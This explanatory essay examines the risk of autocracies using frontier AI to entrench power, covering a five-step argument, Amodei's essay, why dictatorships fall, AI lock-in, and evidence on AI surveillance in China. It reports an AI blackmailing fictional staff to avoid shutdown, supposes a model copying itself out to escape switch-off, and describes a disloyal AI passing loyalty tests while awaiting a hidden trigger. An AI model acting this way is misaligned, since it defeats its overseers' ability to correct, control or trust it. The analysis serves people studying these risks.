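# Autocratic control of frontier AI: the catastrophic risk, and whether it is neglected compared with loss of control

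## What is the risk, and what steps does the argument take?

Autocratic control of frontier AI is a scenario where an authoritarian government controls some of the world's most capable AI systems and uses them to make its rule permanent at home and extend it over other countries. Most people who write about it have the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) in mind, because China has one-party rule and the world's second-strongest AI industry. The argument applies just as well to other autocracies, and to democracies that become autocracies.

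In this scenario, dictators give the orders and AI systems obey them. This differs from the more familiar fear that AI systems will stop obeying people.

### The vocabulary

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the projects that build them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) singles out one such model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, for its skill at cyberattack.

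An *autocracy* is a government whose rulers nobody can remove through free elections or check through independent courts. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia are examples. Such governments are common. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* estimates that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. *Totalitarianism* is an autocracy that tries to control nearly all of public and private life. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in only four years of rule, according to *Risks of stable totalitarianism* by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on which global problems to spend their careers on. Most autocracies are far less extreme. The argument assumes only an ordinary autocracy at the start, but its conclusion concerns the risk of a totalitarian one.

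*Lock-in* occurs when a regime or a set of values becomes so entrenched that it lasts indefinitely. No regime has achieved this, so the examples are hypothetical. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what might follow if AI compressed a century of technical progress into a decade, gives the example of a regime that saves a snapshot of one perfectly loyal AI model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

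A *decisive strategic advantage*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, is a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals combined. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an actor has one depends on the circumstances. A modern air force, with its fuel and spare parts, would have had such an advantage in the year 1000, but no air force has one now. The entry also points out that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it.

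*Loss of control* means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop. For instance, a model might copy itself to outside servers and keep running after its developer tries to switch it off. The definition in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) requires that the systems operate outside *anyone's* control, "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is less strict and requires only that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An AI that obeys a dictator meets neither definition, because the dictator can still reliably direct, modify and shut it down.

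*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei describes a laboratory test at his company, Anthropic, in which researchers told the model Claude that it faced shutdown, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the off switch. Bengio and colleagues allow that the wishes that count could be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An AI police force that carries out a tyrant's every order is aligned with the tyrant, even though it is badly misaligned with everyone else in the country.

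### Five steps

Writers put the argument in different ways, but it comes down to this:

1. Advanced AI becomes a main source of power.
2. An autocracy obtains the best AI, or something close to it.
3. It converts that lead into dominance over other states.
4. AI lets it keep power indefinitely.
5. The result is very bad and nobody can undo it.

**AI as a source of power.** Amodei describes a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how a national security adviser should feel about 50 million such people appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* extends the point to physical production. If a humanoid robot costs $100,000, earns its owner $250,000 a year and costs $25,000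 a year to run, it pays for itself in less than six months, so an economy that reinvested the proceeds could double its stock of robots about twice a year. The earnings figure is an assumption about future robots, and the calculation is rough.

**An autocracy gets frontier AI.** Autocracies can develop the technology too, and they might have some advantages in building on it. They can hold down consumption, reinvest more of their output and ignore environmental rules that slow construction elsewhere. If AI also sets off very fast industrial growth, these advantages could shift power away from democracies, perhaps decisively. Amodei worries more about a feedback loop in AI research, where each generation of models helps design the next, so whoever enters the loop first may be hard to catch.

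**From lead to dominance.** A toy model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows one way a small lead could become a large one. Under ordinary exponential growth, a country that starts slightly ahead on the same curve stays ahead by the same ratio. But suppose growth itself speeds up, so that an economy's size at time *t* is e^(t²), and country A is one unit of time ahead of country B on this curve. Because of that head start alone, A's economy is e^((t+1)² − t²), or e^(2t+1), times the size of B's. That is about 20 times at *t* = 1 and about 150 times at *t* = 2.

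The leader could use its advantage to conquer or threaten its rivals, and 80,000 Hours thinks threats alone might be enough to make them hand over critical systems. It could also avoid confrontation and take what nobody yet owns or defends, by buying up mineral rights, covering stretches of the high seas with solar farms or reaching resources in space first.

**Keeping power.** Dictators today depend on supporters who run the state and put down uprisings, but who can also desert. A dictator whose army, police and civil service consist of loyal machines needs far fewer supporters. Dictatorships have usually fallen to foreign enemies, resistance at home or a bungled succession, and according to the argument, AI could help dictators with all three. 80,000 Hours imagines a ruler solving the succession problem by giving an AI system full control of the military and the surveillance apparatus,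 with instructions to keep pursuing the same goals after the ruler's death. Backup copies and error-correcting software would keep those goals from drifting.

The last step of the argument is that the outcome would be very bad and irreversible. 80,000 Hours argues that permanent totalitarian rule over millions or billions of people could be as bad as human extinction, or worse. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Humanity arguably keeps that potential under a world regime that a revolution could still topple but almost certainly never will. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* still counts this outcome as a disaster, because most of the expected value of the future is lost. So the last step does not require escape to be impossible, only very unlikely.

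### The whole world or one country

A global catastrophe of this kind happens only if all five steps hold. If AI is just one useful technology among many, or if the leading autocracy never gets far enough ahead to dominate its rivals, the world does not end up under a single permanent dictatorship.

A regime can cause a catastrophe within one country without dominating other states, so it does not need a lead in AI. It needs only AI good enough to watch and police its own population. 80,000 Hours calls this the case where "one country is lost" and notes that the government need not invent the tools, since it could "re-invent, buy, copy, or steal" them afterwards. It may not need very good tools either, since *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different kinds of government, found that the features that help authoritarian rule do not depend on highly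 accurate or advanced AI.

The other steps still apply within a single country. AI has to be important enough to change the balance of power between the state and its citizens, the regime has to last, and the result has to be terrible for the people living under it. The regime must also keep foreign powers from overthrowing it, which is much easier than dominating them. Nuclear weapons already give several autocracies much of this protection.

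The smaller catastrophe would still be large. If the country were one of the great powers, a large share of humanity would live under the regime, and the regime would have a say in matters such as how states govern space. 80,000 Hours suggests that entrenchment in one powerful country may be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Amodei describes a version with several such countries, in a world like that of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Rival blocs each have powerful AI, none can defeat the others, and each represses a population that has no comparable AI to defend itself.

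### Three routes to an autocracy with frontier AI

The most discussed route to autocratic control is that an existing autocracy overtakes the democracies that currently build the best models. For now, this mostly means China.

Another route is for a democracy with the best AI to become an autocracy. A small group might seize power using AI systems in place of human supporters (an *AI-enabled coup*), or elected leaders might gradually weaken the courts and elections that constrain them. Neither requires winning an international race, because the future autocrats' own country already has the technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* gives some reason to treat the danger as domestic too, since it found the same patterns under different political systems, including overreliance on automation, the pooling of personal data in central databases and gaps in oversight.

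The last route is theft or copying. Spies could steal a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its output. A rival firm could use *distillation*, training its own model on another's outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities. Or a government could download an *open-weight model*, which its developer lets anyone obtain, run and modify. Amodei adds that a government could seize a foreign company's datacentre within its borders, gaining the *compute*, or computing power, that frontier models need. Having a copy of a model does not by itself put anyone ahead of the original's owner. Theft therefore leads more directly to autocratic control of one country than to world domination, unless the thief has more compute to run the model on or improves it faster.

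The distinction matters for policy as well. Denying chips to Beijing does nothing about a coup in a country that already has them.

### Amodei's version

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, contains the fullest recent statement of the case. It covers five kinds of danger: AI systems with aims of their own, destruction by terrorists and other small actors, the seizure of power, economic upheaval and indirect effects. Amodei thinks the seizure of power probably deserves substantially more worry than terrorism. He argues that autocracies today depend on people, who sometimes refuse to be cruel enough, and that AI would remove this limit. He also argues that other countries without comparable AI could resist such a state about as well as mice could fight a war against humans.

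Amodei names four tools a ruler could use. *Fully autonomous weapons*, in swarms of millions or billions of armed drones, could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. For *surveillance*, a sufficiently powerful AI might break into almost any computer system and make sense of the world's communications. It could then list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. *Propaganda* would come from AI companions that know a person for years and shape their opinions. *Strategic advice* from what he calls a "virtual Bismarck" would help the ruler use the other three tools well and find methods nobody has thought of. Amodei grants that some of these tools have legitimate uses, such as the drones that defend Ukraine.

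The essay then ranks the actors who might use them, "in order of severity", by their access to AI, existing political power and history of repression.

1. The CCP, because China is second only to the United States in AI, is autocratic and already runs a high-tech surveillance state.
2. Democracies competitive in AI. Their safeguards against turning armies and spies on their own citizens depend partly on needing many people to cooperate, and AI tools need few. Some of those safeguards, he adds, are already eroding.
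3. Non-democratic countries with large datacentres, which could seize the machines and run frontier models on them but could not push the frontier forward.
4. AI companies, which lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure but have the models, the expertise and, in some cases, daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users.

Democratic governments thus rank above every dictatorship except China's, which is easy to miss given the essay's heavy emphasis on the CCP.

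Amodei also responds to the objection that nuclear deterrence would prevent a takeover. He argues that powerful AI might find hidden submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or blind the satellites that detect launches, and that a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never offer a clear moment for a nuclear response. He answers a second objection, that defences will keep pace with attacks, by saying that they will do so only for countries with comparable AI. He presents all this as possible, without claiming "certainty or even likelihood", and rates humanity's odds as good if it acts carefully.

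Amodei is also an interested party. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI firms, and the essay's leading remedy, keeping advanced chips out of China, would hold those firms back. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, while others pointed to its $200 million Pentagon contract. Quartz read the essay partly as a positioning statement from someone helping to lead the gold rush he deplores. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, was friendlier, but recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei's ranking suits his interests, since it puts the government of his Chinese competitors at the top and his own industry at the bottom. But he did not have to include AI companies, and he gave second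 place to a group that includes his own government, which was also a customer at the time.

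## Why have dictatorships ended, and could AI remove the causes?

Some claim that AI would let an autocracy keep power indefinitely, which would be unprecedented. So far, every totalitarian regime has collapsed or softened, apart from a few that are less than 80 years old. Whether AI would change this depends on why the others collapsed or softened.

### How dictators lose power

Some dictatorships have ended in military defeat. Stephen Clare's 2024 profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours cites Nazi Germany, Fascist Italy, Imperial Japan and the Khmer Rouge. On a smaller scale, Tanzanian troops drove Idi Amin out of Uganda in 1979.

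Other regimes change when the ruler dies. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death in 1953, and after Mao's death in 1976 Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives an older example, the pharaoh Akhenaten, who suppressed the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten and gave his monuments names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After he died, the old religion gradually returned, and Egyptians demolished many of the monuments.

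Colleagues can also remove a ruler. Todor Zhivkov had run Bulgaria for 35 years when his Politburo forced him out in November 1989. Popular resistance brought down the Shah of Iran, who left the country in January 1979 after strikes had severely disrupted the oil industry and millions of people had marched against him. Sometimes soldiers refuse to attack a ruler's opponents. In February 1986 Ferdinand Marcos sent marines against mutinous troops in Manila. Civilians blocked the road, and the marines would not fire on them. Helicopter crews with orders to attack the mutineers landed and joined them, and within days Marcos had fled.

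The New York Review of Books lists Amin, Zhivkov, the Shah and Marcos among deposed dictators, and calls such men "small fish" beside Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Their cases are better evidence about ordinary autocracy than about totalitarianism.

The causes also depend on one another, because uprisings tend to succeed when someone who could crush them decides not to. In a post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan points out that the Baltic republics showed little sign of resistance until Mikhail Gorbachev let the Soviet satellites go. He also asks readers to imagine how Stalin would have handled Solidarity, the Polish trade union movement.

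The Nazis ruled for 12 years and the Soviet communists for 74, and the Kims have ruled North Korea for 78 years so far. Clare concludes that no oppressive regime has survived "in unchanging form" for more than a century or so. That qualifier matters because the Chinese Communist Party has held power for 77 years, longer than its Soviet counterpart, but its totalitarian period was short if Deng's reforms ended it. A regime that softens but keeps power is still an autocracy, so the record is less reassuring about autocracy than about totalitarianism.

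### Caplan's dilemma

Caplan asked whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck, first in a 2005 summary on Econlib and then in *The totalitarian threat*, a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that totalitarianism is one of the most important global catastrophic risks if the regimes were short-lived by luck, but probably doesn't count as one at all if they were short-lived by nature.

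According to Caplan, these regimes are distinctive because they try to remake human nature. People resist this, so the regimes resort to terror on a massive scale. Over 100 million civilians died under such governments in the twentieth century, and Caplan thinks only a small fraction of the brutality was needed to stay in power. If he is right, a regime that AI made perfectly secure would not necessarily become gentler.

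Caplan argues that succession is the key to a long-lived regime, because a committed leader needs committed heirs. But the heirs must learn about the freer and richer countries they will have to compete with, and what they learn weakens their faith in the system. If the regime shields them from the outside world, it falls dangerously behind. He calls this the "totalitarian dilemma".

His later commentary on Orwell, *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, gives another reason why successors are milder. Stable regimes attract "slightly squeamish risk-averse opportunists", who after two generations vastly outnumber the bloodthirsty believers. He thinks Gorbachev mostly fits this type. He also expects hereditary dictators to be the most likely to give up power peacefully, because they did not have to fight their way to the top. Three generations of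 Kims have ruled North Korea, which counts against this view.

Two developments could free a regime from the dilemma. One is technology that solves succession, such as by extending leaders' lives or identifying people who will stay loyal. The chapter suggests genetic testing to identify them, since political orientation is partly inherited, in a passage that Caplan quotes in *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*. The other development is world government. Without foreign states, nobody could invade, and citizens could not see a better life abroad. According to an earlier profile by 80,000 Hours, a world of many countries would also remove that comparison if all of them were totalitarian. Caplan worries that people might create a world government themselves, out of fear of climate change or engineered pandemics.

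Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years, and last at least a thousand more, at 5%. Cheap genetic screening for personality would raise this to 10% under heavy government regulation and lower it to 3% under reproductive freedom. His estimate depends far more on the number of countries. It is 0.1% if that number does not fall and 25% if it falls to one. Part of that gap is definitional, since a world government can hardly emerge while the number of independent countries stays the same. The 25% is more informative, because it means Caplan thought lasting totalitarianism unlikely even given a single world state. He admitted that all these numbers involve guesswork.

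In his update, Clare treats internal resistance as a separate force alongside war and succession, and makes AI central to the analysis. Rulers' attempts to live longer have had little success. Kim Il-Sung took blood transfusions from young Koreans, and Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev spent millions on research that reportedly produced only a yoghurt drink. A regime would not need a cure for ageing if an AI system kept following its dead ruler's instructions. Clare imagines the regime first gaining dominance abroad, then monitoring everyone's technological progress and attacking anyone who starts to build power. He expects fierce resistance during this process, which is partly why he puts the overall risk below 1%.

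### What AI could take away

The biggest change would be to the army and police. Autonomous weapons that worked as designed would have carried out Marcos's order. Finnveden and colleagues note that many coups and revolutions succeed because essential supporters of the state launch them or let them happen, and loyal machines would do neither. Rebels would then have to defeat the regime at full strength, which would be hopeless if the regime could manufacture as many loyal machines as it wanted.

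Surveillance could stop opponents from organising in the first place. Older police states ran short of people to read letters and listen to tapes. Finnveden and colleagues estimate the cost of the most extreme case, in which a human-level AI watches each person all the time. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year for each citizen, which is far more than a state could pay. But computing prices have historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, and ten years at those rates would bring the yearly cost down to between about $300 and $15,000. The estimate leaves out the cost of cameras and microphones, and it assumes that human-level AI will need no more computing power than a brain.

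AI advisers could replace some of the ministers and generals who are best placed to remove a ruler, and better lie detection could help him screen the rest. But unless machines also install and update these systems, he would have to place more trust in fewer people, including the engineers who do that work. A few engineers who could change whom the army obeys would be more dangerous to him than any faction in a Politburo.

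It is less clear how much autocrats would gain from solving succession. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. But Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power long before old age, whereas Stalin and Mao died in office. Solving succession would greatly help only the few autocrats who have already dealt with every other threat.

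### Could a regime's aims outlast its ruler?

*AGI and Lock-in* contains the most detailed technical argument that AI could remove these causes. It assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, but nothing smarter. Finnveden and colleagues argue that, given AGI, an institution could pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, and say little about whether anyone would do it.

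The institution first has to record its values in enough detail. Writing is a poor way to do this, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never imagined. A stored AI model that had discussed thousands of hard cases with the founders could answer new questions much as they would have.

Next, the record must survive. Suppose each copy of a bit has a 1% chance of flipping, independently of the others. With a majority vote, the chance of a wrong answer is about 1 in 3,400 for three copies and 1 in 100,000 for five, and it falls exponentially as copies are added. Computation can be protected in a similar way if several machines perform each step and pass on the most common result. For a computation of *w* steps, the extra hardware grows only in proportion to log *w*, so the total work is proportional to *w* log *w*. Both methods require errors to be independent.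 A meteor would destroy every copy in a building at once, so the institution keeps copies all over the world.

A perfect record does not guarantee constant goals, though. An AI that governs a country has to keep learning, and what it learns might change what it wants. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- For important decisions, the institution starts up fresh copies of the original system, briefs them in different ways and has them debate the answer.
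- It frequently resets working systems to a state it has already tested.
- Copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more.
- If some argument reliably changes the systems' values, the institution keeps them away from it. In the extreme case it halts philosophy, or even all technological progress.

Testing loyalty is harder. A disloyal system could pass every test while waiting for a signal the testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. Inspecting its internal workings might reveal the plan, but Finnveden and colleagues are unsure how well anyone will be able to do that. They consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid but are less certain of those about alignment and drift.

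In the forum discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, a sceptic argues that genetic chance and bad marriages almost always ruin grand plans within a few generations. That is a good reason to expect dynasties to fail, but it applies much less to a regime that passes on its aims through software.

The most demanding assumption in *AGI and Lock-in* is that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance. That dominance means it can accept slow, heavily supervised AI and forbid everyone else from running anything better. If a regime with rivals constantly resets its AI systems, hides ideas from them or stops research, it risks falling behind countries that do none of this. Caplan's dilemma about human heirs would then apply to AI systems as well.

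However, a regime could become permanent in stages. It could make itself stable for a few decades and use that time to prepare for the next few hundred years.

### Objections from inside the country

Frightened people tell a ruler what he wants to hear. In what the economist Ronald Wintrobe called the dictator's dilemma, the more a ruler represses people, the less he knows about who really supports him. During the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials greatly overstated their harvests, the state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally in Bucharest to show how popular he was, but the crowd booed him on live television, and a firing squad shot him four days later.

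AI could make the problem worse. A model that learns from censored news and cautious conversations may wrongly infer that people are content because they don't complain, and more effective censorship leaves it less evidence of discontent to learn from. If its developers reward it for pleasing the ruler, it may also flatter him as courtiers do.

But a regime could censor the public's model and keep an uncensored one for its leaders. It could also monitor people's movements, purchases and private messages, which are harder to fake than stated opinions. An AI official has no career or family to protect, so it has less reason to exaggerate a harvest, unless its training rewarded good news. Misinformation alone also rarely topples a dictatorship. The Chinese Communist Party survived a famine under Mao, and the Kim family survived one in North Korea in the 1990s. A blunder is most dangerous to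 a regime when a foreign enemy or a disloyal insider can exploit it.

A second objection is that the regime might be unable to control its own AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to autonomous AI as democracies are, just as no autocrat can keep out a global market crash or polluted air. Much of Veitch's case concerns the law, which cannot meaningfully punish an AI system. That would hardly trouble a dictator, who would rely on retraining and off switches. His more serious point is that AI gets harder to withdraw as the basic work of government comes to depend on it. A ruler who has dismissed his human soldiers has nobody to call on if the machines stop obeying.

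Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant regime would need to solve only a fairly easy version of the alignment problem. Its AI systems could be inefficient and no more capable than humans, and their values would only need to be close to the ruler's. If alignment failed anyway, they think the most likely result would be rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics. On that view, the difficulty of alignment makes permanent dictatorship less likely only by making loss of control more likely.

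Mass unemployment might also create new opposition, since millions of people could have no income and little to lose if AI takes most jobs. But they would also have less power. The Iranian strikes hurt the Shah because his government needed oil workers. Finnveden and colleagues point out that once machines do all the essential work, people can no longer harm the regime by refusing to cooperate and would have to attack it. A government that AI had made very rich could also afford to buy them off. The ruler would probably be in the most danger earlier, when jobs are disappearing but the soldiers are still human and have unemployed relatives.

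### What still depends on foreign rivals

These replies are fairly convincing about threats at home. If AI can do the work of soldiers and police, and keeps obeying, it would greatly reduce the threat from popular revolts, most palace coups and soldiers or police who refuse orders. AI might also keep the regime in power after the ruler dies, but this is more doubtful, because the systems' goals would have to stay fixed while they kept learning.

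Foreign rivals are different because they have AI too. Nuclear weapons may deter an invasion, but they did not stop Soviet party members from comparing their country with the West and losing faith. Such disillusionment would matter less in an automated state, because the regime would no longer need the cooperation of most officials and soldiers. It would still matter among the few people who set the machines' goals, as long as people still set them. Competition with rivals would also limit how much speed and new knowledge the regime could give up to keep its AI loyal.

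An autocracy could therefore use AI to far outlast the Soviet Union without conquering anyone. To make its rule permanent, it would probably also need to have no serious rivals, or only rivals that had become autocracies themselves.

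## How well does AI-assisted repression work today?

Some governments already use AI to watch and police their citizens, and researchers have measured some of the results. Most of the evidence comes from China and concerns facial recognition, an older and narrower technology than frontier AI.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most careful study, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts. It identified the contracts that went to facial-recognition firms, 28,023 of which came from the police and other security agencies. In one of these, from 2018, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

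They first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture (roughly, a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation, its security agencies bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. But fast economic growth, for example, might cause both the protests and the purchases. So the economists used the weather, which affects whether people protest but has little to do with police budgets. An algorithm searched 18 weather measures for the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. When they counted only the unrest that these combinations predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

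It is harder to tell whether the technology works. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make AI look like a cause of protest. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours protest leads to less unrest in places that already have more AI. Leaving out the control variables and a negligible term, their basic estimate was:

unrest = 0.92 × W − 0.23 × W × A

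When the weather becomes one standard deviation more favourable to protest, unrest rises by 0.92 where security agencies have an average stock of AI. Where their stock is one standard deviation above average, unrest rises by only 0.69, a quarter less. Where agencies had bought cameras as well as AI, the reduction was about half rather than a quarter. Cameras alone had no clear effect. Neither did AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the result doesn't simply reflect well-run local governments buying more technology.

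This evidence is decent but not overwhelming. The key estimate falls just short of the usual 5% significance level in two of the four main versions. Unlike the weather, a city's stock of AI is not random, and a city that buys a lot of it may also be doing other things to prevent protest. Police hiring does not explain the result, because controlling for it barely changed the estimate. The data also come from news reports, so a city that hid its protests would look like one that had prevented them. Beraja and colleagues reply that censors have generally left local unrest alone, and that the results are similar for more and less sensitive kinds of unrest.

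*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a separate paper presented at a conference in August 2026, offers similar evidence from different data. It used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras by themselves discouraged protest only within about 200 metres, and may have pushed some of it a few streets away. The city-level result is a correlation, so it doesn't rule out other causes.

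The contracts also helped the firms. Within two years of winning its first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products (49% more) than it otherwise would have. About half of these were for commercial customers. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, though they do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

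### Why are there still so many protests?

Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that recorded protest in China kept rising as surveillance grew. Tibetan Review, citing an analysis for Sky News, put the increase at 48% in the first 11 months of 2025. AI may still have suppressed some protest. China's property crisis and unpaid wages gave people many new reasons to complain, and there might have been even more protest without AI.

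Protest counts have also become less reliable. *China Dissent Monitor* (2026) recorded 846 protests between April and June 2026, 45% fewer than a year earlier, and Freedom House, which publishes it, thinks censorship explains much of the drop. In February, the government had told social media platforms to remove content that "incites negative feelings", and posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, fell by about half. Even before this, Freedom House found that two-thirds of a sample of 2,970 Douyin posts about protests had disappeared.

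Most of these protests do not threaten the regime. Homeowners led 36% of those in the second quarter of 2026, often over management fees, and workers led 24%. But some grow quickly and turn political. In August 2025 in Jiangyou, Sichuan, hundreds of people gathered because they thought officials had been too lenient with teenagers who had bullied a girl. Police cracked down, thousands came out that evening, and some chanted "give us back democracy". The authorities regained control, but they used police and censors to do it after the crowd had formed.

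### Xinjiang

The most extreme case is Xinjiang, in China's far west, where the authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. The regional police built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to combine data about residents. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies*, these data include biometric and medical records, utility use, locations, digital communications and databases of second-hand cars. Some of the cameras that feed the platform run software designed to pick out Uyghur faces.

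Officials add information themselves, such as whether someone has donated to a mosque or preached without permission. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the officers' phone app in 2019 and found that the system also flagged people for using too much electricity, and that the app sent officers to investigate. The investigations that *From Democracies to Autocracies* draws on found that simple rules, rather than machine-learning predictions, determined whom to detain, although Carrozza and colleagues describe the risk scoring in Xinjiang as driven by AI.

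According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as "suspicious" in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning the camps, and placed 706 under criminal detention. The software made it easier to choose victims, but people still visited the homes, questioned the suspects and guarded the camps. The government was willing to lock up so many people on such slight grounds that the error rate hardly mattered to it.

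### The people behind the cameras

The rest of China's surveillance also depends heavily on people. The political scientist Minxin Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that the country may have as many as 15 million informants. He estimates that mass surveillance programmes target about 11 to 13 million people (0.76% to 0.91% of the population), so there may be more informants than targets. Only about 3% of the information from the most common type of informant concerns perceived enemies of the state, and the rest is about society generally.

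The government also divides neighbourhoods into "grids" of roughly 1,000 people, each with an attendant who patrols it and reports problems through an app. SSRC's *Under Watchful Eyes* describes how surveillance agents can lose pay if they fail to visit people on the watch list, keep records of their patrols or prevent collective action. Pei told the China Media Project that phone tracking and grid staff were vital during the pandemic lockdowns, while facial recognition did little because people were indoors.

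Pei thinks outsiders overrate the technology. A mask or hat can defeat a facial-recognition camera, and in a dusty country the cameras need constant cleaning. He still considers the system far more effective than East Germany's Stasi, partly because police can locate a person as soon as they switch on a phone. He says its main weakness is that it monitors known threats and cannot foresee unknown ones. He also thinks the system might be overwhelmed if the share of people worth watching rose from 1% to 2%.

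Pei's account and *AI-tocracy* are more compatible than they seem. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer officers in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks. AI can therefore replace some patrol officers even in a system that still needs millions of helpers.

### The problem of false alarms

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that no technical advance will give autocrats precise, predictive control. Any system that labels people as risky needs a threshold. A low threshold flags many harmless people, who may come to resent the government, while a high one misses real opponents.

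Dissidents are rare, which makes this worse. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It will probably catch all ten but also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people change their behaviour to avoid detection, and that local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

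The result depends on the error rate, so their conclusion that more processing power cannot change this arithmetic is too strong. If the system wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 instead of one in 100, there would be about ten false alarms, and half of those flagged would be real threats. A regime could also have a second, more careful system check the 10,000 names the first one flagged, which would help as long as the two did not make the same mistakes. And false alarms restrain a government only if it worries about the anger they cause, a worry that did little to restrain the government in Xinjiang.

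The stronger part of their argument is that some dissent can't be detected in advance because it doesn't exist yet. In June 2026, crowds in Chongqing protested for four days over a man who had killed cats and dogs. Few of them could have known a month earlier that they would protest, so no amount of data would have identified them as protesters.

Their examples also show how badly these systems can work. China's pandemic health codes sent people into quarantine with little explanation or chance to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan reportedly turned the codes of angry bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest. This was deliberate abuse rather than a prediction error, but it still damaged trust in the system. In Iran, cameras that detected women without headscarves did not stop the defiance or prevent millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The government survived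 by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

### Language models

Large language models are much closer to frontier AI than facial recognition is, but most of the evidence on them covers what governments and their contractors have tried, and little of it shows whether those attempts worked.

In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to edit and debug code for a surveillance tool. The users claimed that the tool searched foreign social media for calls to protest against China and passed its findings to the Chinese authorities. That October, OpenAI described a user who wanted help with a proposal to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. In February 2026, it reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to document a campaign against dissidents abroad. By the user's account, the campaign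 involved hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, so it still needed many people. OpenAI has an interest in showing that it polices its products, and its reports leave out anyone who runs an open-weight model privately.

In March 2025, TechCrunch described a database of 133,000 examples of Chinese text that had been found on an unsecured server. The database was meant for a language model that would flag sensitive content, and its examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. Older filters look for banned words, which people evade with slang and allusions, but a language model can recognise a complaint that contains no banned words. Nobody has established who built the system or whether the Chinese government used it.

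Censorship also shapes what Chinese models tell their users. In a 2026 *PNAS Nexus* study, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and foreign models questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused to answer more often, and their answers were shorter and less accurate. This shows that a government can control what a chatbot will discuss, but it doesn't show that the chatbot changes what people believe.

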